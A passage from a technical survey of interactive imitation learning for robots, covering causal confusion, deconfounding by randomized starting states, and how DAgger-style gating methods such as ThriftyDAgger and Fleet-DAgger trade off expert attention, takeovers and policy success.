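The conditions exclude some ordinary robot tasks. Suppose an expert carries full mugs at 10 centimetres a second and empty ones at 30, and nothing the robot senses depends on how full the mug is. If half the mugs are full, a policy trained with squared error learns to carry every mug at 20, which is too fast for full mugs and needlessly slow for empty ones. More labels only make the policy's estimate of that average more precise. Lee and colleagues' person-following robot had a similar problem when the script that labelled its data kept giving pursuit as the correct action after the person had left the camera's view.

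A robot that can detect a mug's weight may still learn it too late to help in that run. For example, if the first sign that the mug is full is spilled coffee, the robot can't recover.

Because the expert knows more than the robot, the labels also never show how to gather information. A person who knows the mug is full has no reason to lift it slightly to test its weight. Swamy and colleagues cite an earlier proof that interactive imitation with memory converges to the QMDP approximation, a policy that acts as if all uncertainty will disappear after the next step and so would not lift the mug just to test its weight.

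Interaction helps most when the hidden variable is missing only from the recordings. Tennenholtz and colleagues study this setting, where the robot can weigh each mug but the demonstrations don't include weights. If an expert labels the robot's own runs, each label is paired with the mug's weight, and a few labels of each kind would show which mugs to carry slowly.

Engineers can sometimes determine in advance whether imitation is possible. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an algorithm for doing this in tasks that involve a sequence of actions. Its example is a driver who reacts to car horns that are missing from the recorded video. The algorithm needs a diagram of which variables influence which, and Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) call this a strong assumption in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*.

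### Randomizing the start instead

For cues the learner can observe, Pfrommer and colleagues offer an alternative that doesn't require the diagram or an expert to label the learner's states. The engineer starts each demonstration in a random state, which is a causal intervention on the starting state. At the first step, the expert hasn't acted yet, so a light that shows the previous action can't reflect anything the expert did. The light therefore shouldn't vary with the starting state, whereas anything the expert responds to should.

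A program then keeps an observed feature only if some variable of the starting state is statistically related both to that feature at the first step and to the expert's action within the next $H$ steps. It masks all other features before ordinary behavioral cloning trains the policy on the rest.

With unlimited demonstrations, this test almost surely never masks a feature that influences the expert. The proof assumes that the causal structure is the same at every step, that the expert uses only features that reflect the underlying state, that the expert reacts within $H$ steps, and that the probabilities vary smoothly. Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that randomizing the start never stops the test from detecting a nuisance cue it would otherwise detect, and that in some systems randomizing helps it detect more.

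The method was tested on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a target with a two-joint arm. A coloured mark in the corner of the image showed the expert's previous action. Masking clearly outperformed plain cloning on both tasks. On the pole task, it did almost as well as covering the mark by hand. It fell further short on the reaching task, probably because the program that compressed the images didn't fully separate the mark from the rest of the scene.

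The guarantee holds in only one direction, so the test can fail to remove nuisance cues. If the fingers' starting positions vary, the program would keep the gripper lamp as a possible cause, because both the lamp and the expert's next action depend on the fingers' position. DAgger handles this case better because the expert labels frame after frame with "close" when the learner holds its open fingers around the mug and the lamp stays dark.

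The method doesn't deal with hidden confounders. It also moves the work from labelling to setting up the scene, because the starting states must cover everything that could occur, including awkward situations. That is easy in a simulator, but a demonstration on a real robot can't start with a mug already slipping out of the gripper.

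## What the methods cost in expert time

People spend time setting up scenes, watching rollouts and driving the arm, and studies of interactive learning count different parts of that time. Li and Zhang, for instance, count each interactive label as a multiple of an offline one but leave out the time it takes to run the robot.

The unit can decide which method looks cheaper. In the 30-second mug rollout, a human takes over for 40 of the 300 steps. Compare that with a full demonstration of the same length:

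| Cost | Full demonstration | Rollout with one takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled states | 300 | 40 |
| Time in control | 30 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Takeovers | 0 | 1 |
| Time watching without control | 0 | 26 seconds |
| Resets of the scene | 1 | 1 |

The expert labels less than a seventh as many states in the rollout as in the demonstration, but both take 30 seconds of the expert's attention, because with a human gate somebody has to watch whenever the robot is running.

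### The price of a corrected minute

If a person supervises 100 one-minute rollouts and controls the robot 10% of the time, the session takes 100 minutes of attention and yields 10 minutes of corrections. The same person could have recorded 100 minutes of demonstrations in that time, so each minute of corrections has to improve the policy as much as ten minutes of demonstrations to be an equally good use of the time.

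Each corrected minute takes less expert time if one person can watch several robots. If the person controls each robot for a share $q$ of the time and watches $k$ robots at once, a corrected minute takes $1/(qk)$ minutes of attention. At $q = 0.1$, that is ten minutes with one robot and two with five. The time needed rises as the policy improves, because takeovers become rarer. A single robot that needs help 2% of the time yields one corrected minute for every 50 minutes of watching.

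Someone also has to put the mug back on the table after each run. Demonstrations need this too, so resets of equal length leave the ratio of ten unchanged, but they limit how many robots one person can handle. If each robot needs six seconds of control per one-minute run, one person could in principle supervise ten robots. If each run also needs a 30-second reset by hand, each robot takes up 36 of every 90 seconds of the supervisor's time, and one person can't keep up with three.

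Some states are hard to restore. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, the operator can rewind the robot by up to five seconds before taking over, so the correction starts before the mistake grows. This doesn't work when a robot hand is turning a marker in its fingers, because moving the hand back doesn't put the marker back. The researchers skipped takeovers for that task and went straight to reinforcement learning.

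Every takeover also interrupts whatever else the supervisor was doing. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, include this in their definition of a supervisor's *burden*,

$$B=C\,(L+I),$$

where $C$ is the expected number of takeovers per run, $L$ is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and $I$ is the length of a takeover. If each of the 100 rollouts needs one six-second takeover and each switch costs 20 seconds, the total burden is 2,600 seconds, or about 43 minutes. That is over four times the 10 minutes in control, but less than half of the 100 minutes that constant watching would take. The formula doesn't count watching, so it suits a supervisor who can do something else until the robot requests help.

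### Gates that request help

*Diff-DAgger* (2024) argues that human gating doesn't scale to many robots learning in parallel, because each robot needs its own person watching it continuously. This is the usual reason for letting a program decide when to call the human. The main designs differ in the signal the program uses to detect trouble.

As Hoque and colleagues describe it, SafeDAgger trains a classifier to predict whether the policy's action would differ from the expert's by more than a set threshold. If the classifier predicts that it would, the expert takes control. A single threshold can make control switch repeatedly between the policy and the expert, much as a thermostat with only one set temperature would keep turning the heating on and off.

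LazyDAgger keeps the classifier but makes it harder for the policy to regain control. While the human is operating the robot, the program can compare the human's action with the policy's directly. It hands control back only when the difference has fallen well below the original threshold (to a quarter of it in the tests below), so takeovers are fewer and longer.

EnsembleDAgger trains several networks on different samples of the same data and gives the expert control when their outputs vary widely. HG-DAgger's doubt threshold is based on the same variation, but it is used to evaluate a finished policy rather than to switch control.

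Hoque and colleagues argue that both signals are incomplete. A large difference between two actions is often harmless while the gripper moves through open air, but a small one matters when the gripper closes on the mug's handle. A state can also be familiar but difficult, such as placing an object on a crowded shelf. The networks may agree there because they were trained on many examples of it, even though the policy often fails.

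ThriftyDAgger therefore combines two signals. The first is *novelty*, the variance of the ensemble's outputs. The second is *risk*,

$$\mathrm{Risk}(s,a)=1-\hat Q(s,a),$$

where $\hat Q(s,a)$ is a network's estimate of the probability that the robot will complete the task if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues by itself, with a small discount for later success. The gate requests help when either signal exceeds its threshold.

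The supervisor chooses a budget $\alpha$, the share of steps that should trigger a request, and the program sets these thresholds by ranking the scores of all states the robot has visited. With $\alpha=0.01$ and 10,000 visited states, only the 100 most novel states exceed the novelty threshold. The program sets the risk threshold the same way and recalculates both after each episode.

The policy regains control only when it chooses nearly the same action as the human and its estimated risk is below the median of the visited states. Half of those states fail the risk condition by definition, so takeovers tend to be long.

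### What the budget limits

Hoque and colleagues compared the gates on a simulated arm that must pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Every method started from 30 demonstrations, or 2,687 labelled steps. The interactive methods then ran for 10,000 steps with a person at a keyboard, while behavioral cloning got 1,317 more demonstrated steps. The attention column below excludes switching time and counts every step of HG-DAgger because its supervisor has to watch throughout.

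| Method | Takeovers | Steps in control | Steps of attention | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, more demonstrations | – | 1,317 | 1,317 | 24% |
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 1,540 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 996 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 10,000 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 4,153 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy with few takeovers, but each takeover lasted 49 steps on average, compared with 14 for HG-DAgger. The person therefore controlled the robot for 42% of the session. Each signal had a budget of 1%, but the budget limits how often takeovers start, not how long they last. ThriftyDAgger also collected 2.4 times as many corrected steps as HG-DAgger, so better timing can't fully explain its higher success rate.

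HG-DAgger requires less than half as many steps of human control as ThriftyDAgger, but if time spent watching the robot counts equally, ThriftyDAgger takes less than half as much expert time overall.

LazyDAgger used fewer steps of human control than behavior cloning from ordinary demonstrations, and its policy succeeded twice as often. SafeDAgger used slightly more than cloning and did no better, perhaps because its human takeovers lasted fewer than five steps on average and so showed only part of a recovery.

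ThriftyDAgger had less of an advantage on two other tasks. In simulated block stacking, its success rate was 52% and HG-DAgger's was 56%, although ThriftyDAgger used 47% more human steps after the initial demonstrations. On a real surgical robot routing a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 tests with 347 corrected steps, and HG-DAgger's succeeded in 10 with 301. A difference of two tests could easily be chance. Cloning never completed the cable task, but it received no data beyond the initial 25 demonstrations.

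These results suggest that a program can choose moments about as useful as those an attentive person would choose, which would save the time that person spends watching. They don't show that the program chooses better moments.

### One person supervising three robots

To measure that saving, Hoque and colleagues asked ten people, some with no robotics experience, to supervise three simulated robots on the ring task. With the program-controlled gates, participants played a card-matching game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots instead. Each participant tried all four methods in random order, for 350 time steps per method.

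| Average per participant | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Robot tasks completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Seconds controlling a robot | 533 | 448 | 415 | 365 |
| Seconds in total | 793 | 613 | 610 | 626 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with the next-best methods, and participants found 58% more card pairs than with LazyDAgger. The times show what a count of control minutes leaves out. Under both HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger, participants spent about 260 seconds not controlling any robot. With HG-DAgger they had to spend those seconds watching, and with ThriftyDAgger they could play cards. (HG-DAgger's sessions took longer partly because the computer had to draw all three robots at once.)

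Participants also rated their mental demand and frustration on a five-point scale. Both were lower with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. People found it hard to keep track of three robots, and they were annoyed by SafeDAgger's repeated requests for help in very similar states.

Even with ThriftyDAgger, though, three robots occupied their supervisor for 58% of the session, so one person could not have handled many more at that level of skill. The study measured how well people and robots worked together during the session, not the quality of a policy trained on the participants' corrections, so it supports the claim about workload better than any claim about data quality.

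### Sharing supervisors across a fleet

Robots sometimes need help at the same time. If ten robots each need help 10% of the time, independently of one another, one robot needs help on average. But about 35% of the time none of them needs help, and about 26% of the time two or more do. A single supervisor would sometimes be idle and sometimes leave robots waiting, so several supervisors sharing a larger group of robots can work more efficiently.

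In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) study how to assign $M$ supervisors to $N$ robots that all run the same policy. A program gives each robot a priority score and sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. Each visit has a minimum length to prevent rapid switching. Supervisors either drive the robot or perform a *hard reset*, physically helping a robot that can't continue, such as one that has fallen over.

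They measure success by the *return on human effort*,

$$\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\text{total reward}}{1+\text{total human time}}.$$

In the experiments, each completed task earns one point, and human time is measured in hundreds of steps. This measure improves on counting labels because it includes resets. However, human time covers only the steps in which a supervisor is helping a robot. It excludes time spent waiting for the next request, which an employer would still have to pay for.

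Their preferred rule assigns supervisors to stuck robots first, then to robots whose networks disagree, then to robots that are likely to get stuck. At the start of training it assigns no one to stuck robots, because an untrained policy would soon get stuck again and a supervisor's time is better used for teaching.

In simulation, 100 robots shared 10 supervisors for 10,000 steps on three tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four legs, and turning a cube in a robot hand. The preferred rule had the highest return on human effort on all three, up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. On the cube task, its lead was smaller and it needed more resets than they did. The researchers suspect the policy couldn't learn this task in the time available, so each reset mainly gave a robot another chance to drop the cube.

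The supervisors in these simulations were trained policies, not people. In a physical test, two people supervised four arms that pushed a cube to a target. The preferred rule again performed best, but only by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues list their method's assumptions, including that all supervisors act alike, understand each robot's situation perfectly and move between robots without delay. Participants in the card-game study disliked SafeDAgger because it made them switch so often, which contradicts the last assumption fairly directly.

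### Gates that miss failures

Like HG-DAgger's doubt threshold, a gate based on disagreement misses any mistake that all the networks share, such as never closing the fingers because the gripper lamp is dark. Such a gate is particularly bad at catching causal misattribution, because the training data that taught one network the wrong cue probably taught it to the others.

*DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) lets the learner finish a rollout, then asks the expert to label only the states where the learner's predictions vary most. It measures this variation by running one network many times with different units switched off. In a simulated car race, labelling the most uncertain 20% of states was enough for the car to learn to complete a lap in every training run, while labelling a random 20% was enough in only 40% of runs. Labelling a random 40% of states also worked every time, so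 many of DAgger's labels were redundant on this task. On HalfCheetah, labelling 10% of states matched DAgger, although neither method reached the expert's level.

But the network sometimes assigned high confidence to a wrong action. The method then skipped the labels that would have corrected it, and the next policy repeated the error. When Haridas and colleagues started without demonstrations, 30 of 50 rounds ended in similar failures, which they think may be a sign of this problem.

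The ring task shows how much a gate can miss when it also controls help after training. With a person on call, the policy trained with LazyDAgger completed only 11 of 20 runs, while HG-DAgger, where the person watched and decided when to intervene, completed all 20. ThriftyDAgger also completed all 20, compared with 18 for a version that used only novelty and 12 for a version that used only risk. Some failures may have come from returning control too early rather than never requesting help.

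A risk estimate can catch mistakes that all the networks share, because it learns from the results of runs rather than from whether the networks agree. But it needs examples of the policy failing, so ThriftyDAgger collected ten extra test runs every 2,000 steps on the ring task. Such runs take little time or effort in a simulator, but on a real arm each one takes time and needs a reset.

Gates can also trigger unnecessary requests for help. In the cube-pushing test, people often had several equally good pushes available and picked one arbitrarily. The networks' predictions then differed, although any of those pushes would have worked. Hoque and colleagues say this partly explains the small margin in the physical test. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) likewise found in simulated driving that uncertainty estimates did not match the moments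 when a human supervisor would intervene. Its method replaces those estimates with a learned score that adapts as the policy changes.

ThriftyDAgger also adapts its thresholds, but it does so to keep the gate triggering at a rate set by the budget. A policy that fails in half of all states would therefore trigger requests about as often as one that fails in almost none.

*Reward-DAgger* (2026) avoids recalibration by ignoring how the policy generates its actions. A general-purpose model estimates task progress from observations, and the gate calls a human based on how this estimate changes over two timescales. People in *Q-OIL* similarly tended to take over when progress stalled. The gate could catch the robot that never closes its fingers, since the mug stays on the table. It would be less likely to catch one that makes steady progress towards spilling the coffee, unless the model recognizes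 a spill as lost progress.

### Comparing corrections with demonstrations at equal effort

The ideal comparison would have one group of operators record demonstrations and another supervise the policy for the same number of hours, including time spent watching and resetting. Many recent comparisons instead hold the number of recordings equal. Yan et al. and Wu et al. do this with robot arms, and *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* compares corrections with extra demonstrations at equal totals of 250 and 300 episodes.

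If a demonstration and a supervised rollout both last a minute, each takes a minute of the expert's attention, so comparing methods at equal numbers of recordings is roughly fair. A comparison at equal numbers of corrected steps would favour takeovers much more, because it would ignore the time the expert spends watching. The gains of 24 and 26 percentage points that Yan and colleagues found with their leader arm therefore probably reflect a real saving in expert time, as long as every supervised run counted as a recording.

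In the metal-bar picking test by Wu and colleagues, each round continued until the operator had taken over three times on each of four versions of the task. The 12 recordings from each round exclude runs that needed no help. If the operator takes over exactly when the robot would otherwise fail, collecting 12 recordings takes about 20 runs with the initial policy, which succeeded 38.9% of the time, and about 43 with the next policy, which succeeded 72.2% of the time.

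By this estimate, operators watched about 63 runs to collect 24 recordings with takeovers, while 24 demonstrations take only 24 runs. The final policies differed by only two test positions. Given the same operator time, extra demonstrations could well have matched or beaten takeovers on this task.

The kitchen task gives a more favourable result. Wu and colleagues report that 45 demonstrations contained 25,694 steps, while 15 demonstrations plus 30 recordings with takeovers contained 20,844. Humans controlled the robot for 52% of the steps in the mixed dataset. If this percentage includes the initial demonstrations, the takeovers added only about 2,300 human-controlled steps, compared with 17,200 for 30 more demonstrations. The mixed dataset still produced the better policy.

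Even if every new step counts as operator attention, takeovers required less than demonstrations, about 12,400 steps against 17,200. But Wu and colleagues report how long operators controlled the robot, not how long they watched it, so this comparison would also change if operators watched successful runs that never entered the dataset. In the same experiment, one round of 15 recordings with takeovers had already raised full-task success from 5% to 20%, while 15 more demonstrations left it at 5%.

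The BEE experiments also allow an estimate of operator attention. On the snack-packet task, an estimated 6 to 12 minutes of online control came from 35 to 70 minutes of supervision, so each minute of control took about six minutes of attention. The ratio was about eight to one on the charger task and only about one and a half to one on the cloth task, where people controlled the robot most of the time. The cloth task therefore ranks highest by control time, although its operator spent the smallest share of supervision only watching.

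Episode counts can also hide the expert time spent on failed attempts. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) collects 60 successful corrected rollouts per task in each of two rounds, for folding a box and hanging up a jacket. Any unsuccessful rollouts take the operator's time but don't count towards the 60. Xu and colleagues similarly use 50 correction episodes for each way of collecting corrections, which makes the comparison fair by episode but doesn't measure the time each method took.

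*Pixel-UMI* also compares training on complete corrected rollouts with training on only the operator-controlled parts. The robot's own successful steps are recorded while the operator watches, so collecting them takes no extra expert time. If they improve the policy, the minutes without a takeover are not wasted, and the break-even ratio of ten in the earlier example is too strict.

Takeovers may also become worthwhile with very large datasets, because further demonstrations stop helping. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot data, describes the PrimeBot household project, which combined 531.7 hours of teleoperation with about 1,000 hours of demonstrations recorded with handheld grippers. In its clothes-folding experiments, additional demonstrations brought diminishing returns, while corrections at the policy's failures kept improving the policy. Once another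 hour of demonstrations adds almost nothing, an hour of supervision can be worth more, even if it is expensive. This result is weak evidence about a new task with only ten demonstrations, where more ordinary recordings may still help a lot.

### Skill, fatigue and disagreement

A minute of attention is also more useful from some people than from others. Wu and colleagues list the need for a skilled operator as a limitation of their system, and note that some tasks may be too difficult to teleoperate at all. But the human study in *Q-OIL* showed that experience doesn't guarantee good corrections.

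If 60% of corrections improve on the robot's action, a rate near the middle of the range in that study, the ten minutes of attention per corrected minute become about 17 per minute of useful correction. This estimate is rough because a correction that is no better than the robot's action may still be harmless, while a poor one can make the policy worse. Better controllers and operator training may therefore save as much time as a better gate.

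Fatigue is harder to assess from these studies. Hoque and colleagues cite it as a reason not to have people monitor fleets for long periods, but the ratings in the card-game study come from sessions of 10 to 13 minutes. Participants found constant watching and frequent interruptions unpleasant within that time, but the study didn't measure how many mistakes a supervisor would miss after several hours. A gate could even make this worse, since someone who receives only a few calls per hour may need longer to understand each situation.

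Disagreement between operators takes up more expert time because the policy has to learn several ways of doing the same task. It can also cause the gate to make unnecessary requests for help, as in the cube-pushing test. Assigning each task to one operator would avoid some of this, but it conflicts with the main advantage of a fleet, which is that any free supervisor can help any robot.
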